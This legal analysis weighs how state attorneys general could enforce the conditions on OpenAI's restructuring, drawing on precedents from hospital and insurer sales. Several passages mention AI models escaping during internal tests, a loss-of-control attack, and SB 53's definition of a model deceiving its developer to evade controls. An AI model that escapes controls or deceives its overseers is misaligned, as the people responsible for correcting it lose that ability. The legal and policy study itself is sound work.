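Consumer law also lets a developer reduce its legal risk by promising less, because a deception claim punishes a company for breaking its promises. For example, OpenAI undertakes in its *Preparedness Framework* to work with outside evaluators, but in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* it only "may solicit and obtain input" from them, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. The nuisance claim does not have this weakness, because a test is just as dangerous whether or not the company promised to be careful.

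### The state's AI safety law

SB 53, a California AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

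SB 53 does not appear in the caption of Bonta's complaint either, and it may be a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack does not seem to have physically hurt anyone. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

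Bonta could instead argue that OpenAI broke its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it wrote to comply with SB 53. The law makes such a breach punishable. OpenAI would argue that most of the framework does not cover its internal tests. Bonta could reply that SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use, so a framework that did not address them would itself break the law.

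His best argument under SB 53 might be that OpenAI violated the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. That claim would be close to what he already alleges under section 17200, but SB 53 carries a much larger penalty for each violation. He would have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, whereas under section 17200 he only has to show that they were likely to mislead people about how carefully the company ran its tests.

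## Enforcing the conditions in court

No court has yet interpreted the conditions. California's November 2026 suit relies on consumer and nuisance law instead, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. To enforce the conditions, an attorney general could sue for breach of an agreement or argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties to the charity. Suing over an agreement works well when OpenAI misses a deadline or leaves a seat unfilled. But most bad safety decisions wouldn't clearly break any of the agreed terms, so the state would have to prove a breach of duty, which is much harder.

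### Whether the California memorandum is a contract

A "memorandum of understanding" can be a binding contract or a nonbinding statement of intent. A judge would ask whether the two sides meant to be bound, and the memorandum the California Attorney General signed contains good evidence that they did. The words "It is therefore agreed" come before the promises. The signatories declare that they have authority to bind their parties, San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

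A contract also needs an exchange. OpenAI made its promises in return for Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring, on which about $19 billion of funding then depended. Giving up a lawsuit that one could have brought in good faith is enough to meet this requirement.

OpenAI's best counterargument is based on the heading above its promises, "Representations". A representation is normally a statement of fact ("the roof doesn't leak"), while a promise concerns the future ("I'll repair the roof"). OpenAI could claim that it only described the structure it was about to create, and that the remedy for a false description is for Bonta to withdraw his own promise. But a judge would probably treat the terms on annual reports and quarterly meetings as promises, because OpenAI could not describe future reports and meetings without promising them.

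Paragraphs 22 and 28 record that Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, which protects him if that information was false. For example, if OpenAI had told him in October 2025 that the Safety and Security Committee approved every major release, when it had never approved one, he could argue that OpenAI obtained his agreement by misrepresentation. If the committee did approve releases in 2025 but stopped in 2027, OpenAI's statement would have been true when it was made, and he would have to sue for breach instead.

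The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. A court can award damages for a broken contract, but California loses no money if OpenAI Group publishes its report six months late. Bonta would instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Judges grant this only if they can tell the defendant exactly what to do, which makes the requirement to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" harder to enforce than the requirement to hold four meetings a year.

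### Whom the memorandum binds

The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that is now the Foundation. OpenAI Group did not sign. Not For Private Gain notes that the company filed its certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025. The memorandum is dated the day before, so the company in its present form could hardly have signed it. Bonta could have required it to sign as soon as the deal closed, and it is surprising that the memorandum contains no such requirement.

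OpenAI Group has to do much of what the conditions require, including publishing the annual report and keeping a majority of independent directors. If it fails, Bonta's strongest claim is against the Foundation, which promised that these things would happen. The Foundation could not easily argue that it did not control the company, since the memorandum says it keeps "control and oversight". A judge could order the Foundation to use its powers, including the power to replace the company's directors, but this would take longer than ordering OpenAI Group to act directly.

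Bonta also has two arguments for holding OpenAI Group directly responsible. First, the memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", and OpenAI makes some of the promises, such as the one about teenagers, under that name. Second, section 1589 of California's Civil Code treats someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a transaction as consenting to the obligations that come with it, if they know about them. OpenAI Group got its investors' money and its freedom from profit caps through this transaction.

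OpenAI could reply that paragraph 23 limits the terms to the named parties, and that a company in which outsiders own about three-quarters of the shares is not a subsidiary in the ordinary sense. Bonta could reasonably sue both entities and leave the question to the judge.

The state would also have difficulty enforcing the committee's approval right, because it is not a party to the contract that creates that right. If OpenAI Group ignored the committee and the Foundation's board did not sue, an attorney general would have to take action against the Foundation for failing to protect its own rights.

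### What force the Delaware statement has

California's document is an agreement between two parties, while Delaware's Statement of No Objection is, by its title, a declaration by one official. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitments as a "condition to issuing" the statement. The governor's office called the outcome both an "agreement" and a "settlement", but a judge would care less about these labels than about whether OpenAI made promises in order to get the statement.

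A conditional non-objection has little force without such promises. The recapitalization closed on the day Jennings announced her statement of non-objection, so withdrawing it now would not reverse anything. To enforce a condition, she would have to show that OpenAI promised to meet it.

Jennings could argue that the commitments amount to a contract, since OpenAI gave them in return for her decision not to object. She could also rely on promissory estoppel, which lets courts enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. She let the deal close without suing, and she would have a hard time getting that chance back.

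A contract matters less to Jennings than to Bonta, because she can sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty in a Delaware court under Delaware law. A board that let the Foundation break a written commitment to her office would struggle to explain how the breach served the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

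### Proving that directors breached their duties

A claim for breach of duty does not depend on how OpenAI and the states worded the conditions. The attorney general would have to prove that the Foundation's directors breached their duty of loyalty or care and, to recover money, that the charity suffered a loss.

Courts usually defer to directors under the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favor. The state would have to rebut it with evidence of disloyalty, bad faith or carelessness before a judge would review the decision itself. In Delaware, directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, which means something close to reckless indifference.

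The rule is sensible because judges have no special talent for running companies and a failed gamble always looks worse in hindsight. But its usual justification applies poorly to an AI developer. Shareholders choose a company's directors, hope to profit from the risks they take, and can sell their shares if they disagree, whereas the public did not choose the Foundation's directors and cannot opt out of a dangerous release.

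If most of the directors who made a decision had a significant personal stake in it, a court stops deferring to them and requires them to show that the decision was fair. On a committee of five, that would normally mean three people. D'Angelo's shares in the chipmaker Cerebras would not be enough unless other members had similar interests, or he had misled or controlled them.

The state could also argue that directors had failed to watch for danger at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream company Blue Bell sued its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for receiving reports on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was central to the company's business.

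The Foundation has a safety committee, so its directors are in a better position than Blue Bell's were. But if nobody had to tell the committee about escapes during internal tests, Jennings could argue that the directors had left a gap in oversight where the danger was greatest. She would still need to show bad faith, for example that the directors knew about the gap and chose to ignore it. Delaware judges have described such claims as among the hardest to win in corporate law.

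A missed appointment would have been easier to prove. If the Foundation had not appointed Christiano or anyone else by 28 October 2026, Bonta would have needed only the closing date of the recapitalization and the names of the directors on each board, and neither side would have needed an expert witness.

Now suppose that the committee approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The state would have to:

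- find out what the tests had shown before the release
- prove that committee members knew about the danger or deliberately avoided finding out
- rule out honest explanations, such as a belief that the model would help more hospitals than it harmed
- answer OpenAI's own experts, who would testify that a reasonable developer could have released it

The case becomes much easier if the committee votes to halt the model and OpenAI Group releases it anyway. The judge can compare the dates of the vote and the release without deciding how dangerous the model is. The committee should therefore put its objections in writing. Kolter testified that the committee had caused some delays just by asking for more information. That may work well while managers cooperate, but a court cannot enforce a request for information as if it were a refusal.

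### What a court could order

The most realistic remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to keep a specific promise, and attorneys general have sought such orders against hospital buyers. Sales of shares to outsiders make little difference to this remedy, because an investor has no right to expect OpenAI to break its agreements.

An injunction would be the most useful remedy before a release or a sale. Judges can grant a temporary one within days if the state is likely to win and waiting would cause serious harm. Bonta could easily justify a short injunction to stop the Foundation from approving a takeover until he had received his 21 days' notice. He could block a model's release only if he learned of it in time and persuaded the judge that releasing the model would break a promise or a duty.

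A court is less likely to order longer supervision. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk asked in April 2026 for an order that would have put every future product release, fundraising round and corporate transaction under a federal judge's continuing authority. OpenAI (2026) told the court that this was "not remotely administrable" because the judge would have to police business decisions indefinitely. It also objected that the order would displace "the ongoing supervisory role" of the two attorneys general. If Bonta or Jennings asked for something similar, OpenAI could still object to the burden on the judge, but its objection about displacing the attorneys general would hardly apply. A narrow order, such as one requiring OpenAI to report every loss of control within three days, would have a better chance.

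A court can also remove directors. Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI answered that section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general ask for this. It added that California's attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited, over Wounded Warriors Support Group and Help Hospitalized Veterans. Bonta could use OpenAI's arguments himself, although the Foundation might respond that Delaware law governs who sits on its board.

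Removing directors doesn't deprive outside investors of anything, so a court could still do it after a stock market listing. But judges reserve removal for serious misconduct, and the remaining directors would normally choose the replacements. If a court removed one or two people, the others who sit on both boards would still have a majority. The court would have to remove all nine to leave the choice of replacements to Kolter and Christiano, which is hard to imagine without a scandal involving the whole board.

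Surcharge is a court order that makes directors personally repay the money they cost a charity. It suits cases such as a director arranging for the Foundation to sell shares too cheaply to his own investment fund, but not the reckless release of an AI model, which might make the Foundation richer. Many Delaware corporations also excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though state law doesn't let them excuse disloyalty or bad faith. And if a bad decision cost the Foundation $20 billion, few directors could repay more than a small part of it.

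Reopening the recapitalization is the least realistic remedy. When Musk asked for this, OpenAI replied that both attorneys general had approved the transaction and that he had not tried to stop it before it closed. His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself". Bonta would have a better case than Musk if he could prove that OpenAI had hidden something important from him. But a court would still have to cancel shares or return billions of dollars, and restore the old profit caps, which would hurt investors who had done nothing wrong. Each new sale of shares makes this harder, and a public listing would make it practically impossible.

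A judge could more easily leave the transaction in place and compensate the Foundation. Suppose OpenAI had concealed a valuation showing that the Foundation deserved 30% of the company instead of 26%. OpenAI Group could correct this by giving the Foundation new shares equal to 5.7% of those existing at the recapitalization, worth about $29 billion at the $500 billion valuation at the time. The other shareholders would object to their combined stake falling from 74% to 70%, but nobody would have to return any money.

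### Who else can sue

The public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, as the Delaware Court of Chancery held in the Howard Hughes case. Members of the public also cannot enforce the California memorandum, whose terms apply only to its parties.

Directors are the most important exception. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets a charity's directors, officers, and members sue over a breach of charitable trust, as well as people with a contractual or property interest in the matter. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who sues can continue the case even if the board votes the director out.

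Delaware law is less generous to directors who want to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director of a business corporation sue on the company's behalf, partly because shareholders could do so. The Foundation has no shareholders, so a judge might rule differently for its directors. If Kolter or Christiano thought the rest of the board was ignoring the mission, he might be able to sue even if both attorneys general had lost interest. He would also have seen documents that the states have not. But a worried director would probably go to Jennings or Bonta first, since they have the lawyers and an undisputed right to sue.

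California's section 5142 also lets people sue if the attorney general has granted them relator status. Bonta refused it to Musk, but an attorney general who wanted a case brought and lacked the staff might grant it to a more suitable plaintiff, such as a nonprofit with AI experts and no competing business.

A donor may have a claim over their own gift, but only if its terms are specific enough. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that the money came with enforceable promises.

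### What happened to Musk's case

Musk originally made 26 claims in his federal lawsuit, three of them on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those three because he lacked standing. He could continue with claims of his own, including one for breach of charitable trust over the use of his donations.

The standing rule made it hard for Musk to choose a remedy. In January 2026 he asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, which would have taken money from the charity he said he was defending. In April, three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. OpenAI argued that this turned his case back into a claim on the charity's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not bring. An attorney general doesn't face this problem, because recovering money for the charity is part of the office's job.

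Only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained by trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims.

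Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be hard to win. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on any appeal by early December 2026.

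OpenAI's victory therefore did not settle whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether general donations like Musk's can create an enforceable trust. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Musk caused some of the difficulty himself, since another donor might have sued earlier and would probably not have owned a competitor. But any donor would have had the same problem with standing.

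Musk lost because he missed a three-year time limit. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover its property (Government Code section 12596), and four years to sue over a broken written contract. Bonta and his successors could therefore bring some charity claims about the recapitalization until 2035, although a court would be much less willing to disturb it by then.

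### From the easiest condition to the hardest

The ranking below is for cases where an attorney general already suspects a breach and has to prove it to a judge. It is based on how clearly OpenAI made each promise, how much of the evidence the state could get, and whether the judge would have to second-guess anyone's opinion.

| Rank | Condition | What the state would have to show | Main difficulty |
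|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two Foundation-only directors, including the committee's chair | Who sits on each board | California's reference to a "current" director |
| 2 | 21 days' notice of listed changes | The Foundation consented without giving full notice | Whether a reduction in the Class N rights was "material" |
| 3 | The Foundation's right to appoint directors, and its six vetoes | OpenAI Group acted without the Foundation's approval | The Foundation's board may approve too readily |
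| 4 | Annual public report | No report appeared | No fixed date or required contents, and OpenAI Group did not sign |
| 5 | The committee's power over releases | OpenAI Group went ahead without approval or against an order | The contract is secret and its scope uncertain |
| 6 | Majority of independent directors | The board misjudged its members' independence | The board itself makes that judgment |
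| 7 | Mission-only rule | Directors considered profit in a safety decision | Their reasons are private, and the state cannot normally sue OpenAI Group's directors over them |
| 8 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI did practically nothing | No standard for how much it must do |
| 9 | Stopping to assist a safer competitor | OpenAI should have stopped | The memorandum only requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter |

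The Foundation's vetoes rank high for enforceability partly because they are also in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. The annual report would rank higher if it had a deadline. If no report appears by the end of December 2026, Bonta will have a straightforward case in principle, and he could probably get the report by sending a firm letter. A judge could order OpenAI Group to publish a report, but could not easily force it to include revealing information.

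The conditions that matter most for AI safety tend to be the hardest to enforce in court. A second Foundation-only director is useful, but the mission-only rule could affect every major decision about a dangerous model, and the state would have great difficulty proving a violation. The committee's power over releases is the most valuable condition that a court could realistically enforce, but only if the committee blocks a release and OpenAI Group openly defies it. If the committee approves a model it should have stopped, the attorney general would have to overcome the business judgment rule.

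## What became of conditions on earlier charity sales

The OpenAI conditions are barely a year old, but attorneys general have attached conditions to sales of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers for decades. Some of those conditions have had time to succeed or fail. Typically, a charity that runs hospitals is short of money and finds a company to buy them. The attorney general lets the sale go ahead if the buyer promises, for example, to repair the buildings, treat poor patients and keep emergency rooms open. In four large deals from Missouri, Massachusetts and California, promises to pay money held up better than promises to keep a service running.

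### Spending deadlines in Kansas City

In 2003 HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought nine hospitals in the Kansas City area for $1.125 billion from a charity called Health Midwest. The attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas wanted a say over the proceeds, and Health Midwest sued both to prevent it. It then settled with Missouri and agreed to create a health foundation in Kansas City, which would receive 80% of the net proceeds.

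Chief Judge Pfeiffer (2017) detailed HCA's promises in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC*. HCA had to spend or commit $300 million on capital projects in the first two years and $50 million in each of the next three. It had to report on this spending every year and pay any shortfall to the new foundation.

Missouri's attorney general reserved the right to enforce these terms, but the Kansas City foundation brought the lawsuit, in 2009. It had repeatedly asked HCA for information and received too little detail to tell whether the company had kept its commitments, according to the Health Forward Foundation's *Health Care Foundation Files Lawsuit Against HCA*. HCA argued that the foundation had taken on Health Midwest's obligations under the contract but not its rights, and so could not sue. The judges disagreed,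 because HCA had signed an agreement that let the foundation enforce the contract.

HCA had spent more than $450 million within the five years, as promised, but too much of it late. The court awarded the foundation $165.7 million for the shortfall in the first two years, which means HCA had spent or properly committed only about $134 million of the $300 million due by then. HCA called the award a penalty. Pfeiffer answered that the timing was part of what HCA had agreed to give in exchange for the hospitals. The two sides then settled, and the foundation received the money about 12 years after the deadline HCA had missed. The foundation's share was roughly $160 million after legal fees, according to the Health Forward Foundation's *Health Forward, HCA agree on settlement to resolve litigation*.

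HCA paid much less over another promise in the same deal. It had agreed to provide at least $653 million in charity and uncompensated care over ten years, and it settled the dispute over that promise for $15 million, according to KCUR's *HCA Midwest Health To Pay Additional $15M* (2015). The trial judge had found that HCA offered no documents or witnesses to show it had provided the required care, Insurance Journal (2013) reported. HCA may still have provided most of it. The clause requiring HCA to pay any shortfall covered only capital spending, so for charity care the foundation would have had to prove how much harm the community had suffered.

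### Five years of monitoring in Massachusetts

In 2010 Massachusetts's attorney general, Martha Coakley, recommended that a court approve the sale of Caritas Christi, a struggling Catholic charity with six hospitals. The buyer was Steward, a new company that belonged to the private equity firm Cerberus. State officials had few alternatives and regarded the proposal as good fortune, according to Brookings' *Lessons from the collapse of Steward Health Care*. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) lists what Steward promised, including to:

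- spend or commit $400 million on capital projects within four years, or give the shortfall to a charity of Coakley's choice
- keep all six hospitals open for three years, and for two more unless a hospital kept losing money and went through a long review
- avoid selling the system, listing its shares or borrowing to pay dividends for three years
- cooperate with the attorney general's investigations as if it were still a charity
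- pay $1.5 million toward five years of monitoring

Steward kept most of these promises. By November 2014 it had spent or committed $423 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), which based that figure on information from Steward.

The exception was a hospital in Quincy that Steward bought in 2011 and promised to maintain for ten years. The promise allowed Steward to close the hospital early if it had sustained losses, but not before about October 2018. Steward closed it in December 2014. Less than three weeks later, the attorney general's office agreed not to enforce the promise, and in return Steward agreed to run an emergency facility in Quincy for two years and some other services until 2018. Steward had clearly broken its promise, and the office's right to sue was undisputed. But the hospital had lost $20.5 million on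 its operations in 2013 and was losing patients, whom a court order would not have brought back.

The monitors also saw that Steward as a whole was in financial trouble. At the end of 2014 it had enough cash for about two days and owed more than its assets were worth. The office published these figures in its final report on 30 December 2015, and then the monitoring stopped.

Nine months later, Steward announced that it would sell its hospital buildings and land for $1.25 billion and rent them back. Cerberus received a $484 million dividend from the deal, according to Agarwal and Goldstein's timeline, *The Long, Twisting Tale of Steward Health Care*. The three-year ban on selling the original hospitals or borrowing to pay dividends had expired in 2013. Steward went bankrupt in May 2024 owing $6.6 billion in long-term rent, and closed two Massachusetts hospitals that August, including one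 of the original six. Governor Maura Healey, who had been attorney general when the monitoring ended, said she had no authority to stop the closures.

A longer ban might not have saved Steward, which badly needed cash and might have failed sooner. But it could have stopped Cerberus from taking nearly half a billion dollars out of the company.

### A bankruptcy court removes California's conditions

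After a hospital owner failed, a court removed the conditions that California's attorney general had imposed on its hospitals. In 2015 the office approved a plan for the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital to rescue a Catholic hospital system, later called Verity. It imposed more than 20 conditions on each of two hospitals in Santa Clara County. Both had to provide emergency services for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale*. The conditions were supposed to bind "any and all current and future owners".

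Verity went bankrupt in August 2018 and arranged to sell the two hospitals to Santa Clara County. Its bankers had contacted more than 170 potential buyers, but nobody else made a bid. The county's contract allowed it to refuse the hospitals if the conditions still applied. Attorney General Xavier Becerra offered to waive five conditions and tried to keep the rest.

*Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, let the county buy the hospitals free of all the conditions. The judge held that Becerra had given up his right to object because his office had filed a paper five days before the hearing stating that he "does not object to the sale". The office had considered adding a footnote to preserve its objections but left it out. Bonta's office was more careful with OpenAI and expressly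 reserved its rights.

The judge would have ruled against Becerra even without this mistake. California law lets the attorney general review the sale of a nonprofit hospital to a for-profit company, but not to a county. Becerra's office had written that its conditions bound every future owner, but this could not expand its authority, because the conditions were enforceable "only to the extent that they are supported by California law". A federal district court refused to block the sale, which closed in March 2019.

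Patients may have lost little, since California counties have a legal duty to care for poor residents. But Verity also sold hospitals to private companies, which used the bankruptcy to resist conditions too. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2019) explained that one buyer listed the conditions it would accept, and that its contract let Verity ask the court to remove any others. In 2020 Becerra set 21 conditions on the sale of another Verity hospital to Prime Healthcare. Verity challenged three of them, on charity care and community services, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Verity gets OK to sell 384-bed bankrupt hospital to Prime Healthcare*. An order the California Attorney General published shows that Becerra, Verity and Prime then agreed to a sale without the additional conditions, and the court withdrew an earlier ruling on them.

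### Blue Cross of California pays once

Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, mainly had to hand over its wealth, rather than keep a service running for years. State regulators let it become a for-profit company in 1993 without requiring a formal distribution to charity. The following year, the state's Department of Corporations decided that this had failed to protect the charity's assets, according to Consumer Reports (2013). The department refused Blue Cross's offer of $100 million, and the company eventually gave more than $3.2 billion to two new health foundations.

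The department had hired independent consultants to help value the company, and the foundations received both cash and shares, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). *Section 1399.72* of the California Health and Safety Code (2017) requires nonprofit health plans to set aside their fair market value for charity before converting.

Once Blue Cross had paid, it had no further obligations. The two California foundations did not depend on the insurer's goodwill, and three decades later one of them, The California Endowment, was independent enough for its head to sign the petition against OpenAI's restructuring. A foundation can still spend its money badly, however, and Managed Care's *Health plan foundations* criticized the vague missions of several created by similar deals.

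The closest equivalent in the OpenAI deal is the Foundation's stake in the company. The stake may well outlast most of the other terms, but it does little for safety.

### Why some conditions held

| Promise | Who checked it | Who would receive money after a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA: $450 million in capital spending over five years | The Kansas City foundation, then the courts | The foundation | Late, and HCA paid about $160 million after legal fees |
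| HCA: $653 million in charity care over ten years | The foundation, then the courts | The foundation, if it could prove the harm | $15 million settlement |
| Steward: $400 million in capital spending over four years | The attorney general, with money from Steward | A charity of the attorney general's choice | Met, according to Steward's figures |
| Steward: keep the Quincy hospital open for ten years | The attorney general | No fixed payment | Closed after three years |
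| Verity: provide emergency and other services for ten years | The attorney general | No fixed payment | Removed after three years |
| Blue Cross: transfer its assets to charity | The Department of Corporations | Not applicable | Paid in full |

Clear wording helped but was not enough. Steward's promise to keep the Quincy hospital open was easy to check, but it still failed because it required Steward to keep funding a hospital that was losing money. The spending promises did better because they had deadlines and the buyer had to pay any shortfall.

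The Kansas City foundation also had a strong reason to go to court because it would keep whatever it won. The lawsuit took more than seven years, and the court awarded $22.4 million for legal fees and costs alone. That is more than three times what California's Department of Justice estimated a specialist AI team would cost in its second year. An attorney general with hundreds of other cases might have accepted a small settlement much earlier.

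Massachusetts had a monitor with its own budget, and the monitor gave a detailed and accurate warning about Steward's finances but had no power to act on it. More recent conditions are meant to provide that power. In Rhode Island, Attorney General Peter Neronha approved the sale of two hospitals on terms that let his office appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes over management, if their finances become unstable. He also required $50 million in capital spending over three years, according to News From The States' *Rhode Island pushes oversight private equity health care other states should follow*.

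The expiry of conditions did as much damage as breaches of them. Steward had kept nearly all its promises to the attorney general by the time they expired, and it collapsed years later. A hospital company will not accept every condition forever, because neighborhoods change and some hospitals become unnecessary. But a five-year limit encourages an owner who dislikes the conditions to wait them out.

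Four deals are too few to show how often conditions like these fail, and a collapse attracts more attention than a hospital that keeps its promises. Brookings found that regulation of hospitals in the Steward case was "at times weakly enforced, at other times absent", but it studied one company and looked at state and federal oversight in general. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to follow many sales, including the uneventful ones.

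### How OpenAI's conditions differ

Conditions on hospital sales mostly concern hospital beds and spending. When HCA and the Kansas City foundation disagreed about what counted as capital spending, the court could rely on standard accounting rules that neither side had written. There is no comparable standard for when an AI model is safe enough to release. The closest is OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which the company can rewrite.

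The two states could have set OpenAI requirements that are easier to measure, such as full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee, or a minimum budget for safety research with any shortfall payable to an independent laboratory. OpenAI might have tried to satisfy a spending rule by relabeling ordinary engineering as safety work. HCA tried something similar when it counted vague plans for new hospitals as commitments to spend, but the court rejected that argument. OpenAI's first year also suggests that deadlines help. The company met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director, but the annual report, which has no fixed date, is apparently still missing.

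Safety conditions should be easier than hospital conditions to enforce against a company that is running out of money. A judge can't realistically make a bankrupt company staff an emergency room for seven more years, but can order it not to release a model, because holding a model back costs nothing up front. But a company close to bankruptcy would have the strongest reasons to release a model early, and the judge would have to act before the release.

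The biggest difference is that OpenAI's charity is still in control. After an ordinary hospital sale, the charity no longer runs the hospitals, and the new owner's special obligations to the attorney general end when its promises expire. But the two attorneys general will supervise the OpenAI Foundation for as long as it exists. If the foundation's directors let investors strip OpenAI Group of cash, as Cerberus did with Steward, Jennings could sue the directors for disloyalty even if no written condition covered the payment.

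But this arrangement leaves no plaintiff like the Kansas City foundation, which gained from every dollar it recovered from HCA. The OpenAI Foundation would be suing a company that it partly owns and that has most of the same directors. Nobody else would make money by enforcing a safety condition, so enforcement is left to the attorneys general.

Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley made oversight easier by obtaining the right to enforce parts of the purchase contract between Caritas and Steward. The published conditions on OpenAI don't give Bonta or Jennings a similar right over the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. With that right, either could go to court if the company ignored the Safety and Security Committee and the Foundation did nothing.

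Massachusetts later used the same idea for an outside monitor. A 2018 agreement with the state required the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health to hire one, and the group chose the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The attorney general approved the terms and became a third-party beneficiary of the firm's contract, which generally means the office can enforce the contract without having signed it. California and Delaware could ask for the same rights over OpenAI's contracts with the outside groups that now assess its models.

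## What could weaken or end the conditions

The California memorandum has no expiry date. Under paragraph 27, it ends only if the attorney general and the Foundation both consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot wait for it to lapse, as Steward's owners could in Massachusetts, where Steward's promises ran out after a few years. However, several of the most important terms last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, so OpenAI could escape those terms while the memorandum was still in force.

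### Ending or changing the memorandum

A future attorney general could release OpenAI from the California Attorney General's memorandum by signing a letter, without consulting the public or asking a judge. If Bonta had sued in 2025 and settled through a court judgment, OpenAI would now need a judge's permission to change the terms. The memorandum has no clause on amendments, so under ordinary contract law the attorney general and OpenAI can also agree to rewrite any paragraph.

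A lenient attorney general probably wouldn't cancel the whole agreement. Massachusetts kept its agreement with Steward but agreed not to enforce the promise about the Quincy hospital. California could likewise agree not to enforce an inconvenient paragraph and keep the rest in force.

The conditions are harder to weaken because OpenAI also made separate commitments to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. OpenAI would need both the California and Delaware offices to excuse it from most conditions, but either office can go to court alone. When the deal closed, Jennings said that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, were committed to their "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. If one office loses interest, the other can still enforce the conditions, which is their best protection against a single weak or friendly official.

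### Giving up the Class N stock

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give up the Class N stock. If the board gave it up, the Foundation would lose its six vetoes and its right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It would keep its ordinary shares, its free access to research and staff, and the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right. But OpenAI Group's board and the other shareholders could then rewrite the company's certificate, including the mission-only rule, and the Foundation's ordinary shares would not be enough to stop them.

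If the board parted with the stock, it would probably be because a wealthy investor had asked for it. The board could also have a good reason, such as giving the stock to a new charity whose directors had no ties to OpenAI Group, which would improve on the present arrangement.

It is unclear whether the Foundation would have to warn Bonta before giving up the stock. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to "a change of control of the PBC", but does not mention giving up the stock. OpenAI could argue that a change of control means somebody else taking over, and that canceling the stock would leave the company under nobody's control. Bonta has the better argument, because paragraph 2 ties the Foundation's control to the stock, so control must change if the Foundation gives the stock up.

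Suppose the Foundation does give notice. Within the 21 days, Bonta could:

- reject the notice if it left out material facts
- hire a valuation expert at the Foundation's expense
- demand the board's papers and question directors under oath
- ask a judge for a temporary injunction

The attorney general would have to work quickly. If the notice arrived at 6 p.m. on Friday 18 December 2026, it would count as filed the following Monday, and the Foundation could act on 11 January. Excluding Christmas and New Year's Day, his office would have 13 working days.

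Bonta could not refuse on his own authority and would have to persuade a judge that the directors were about to breach their duties. OpenAI would reply that California had agreed to leave the decision to them. But the memorandum settles only who decides, and paragraph 5 still requires directors to decide loyally and in support of the mission. Nine of the eleven directors would be voting to abolish the Foundation's power to remove them from the company's board, which would look bad in court. Not For Private Gain's 2025 argument that the nonprofit had no legal power to give up control would also become relevant again.

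An encouraging precedent comes from Pennsylvania. In 2002 the state's attorney general obtained an injunction that stopped the charitable trust controlling Hershey, the chocolate maker, from selling the company. The court acted within weeks.

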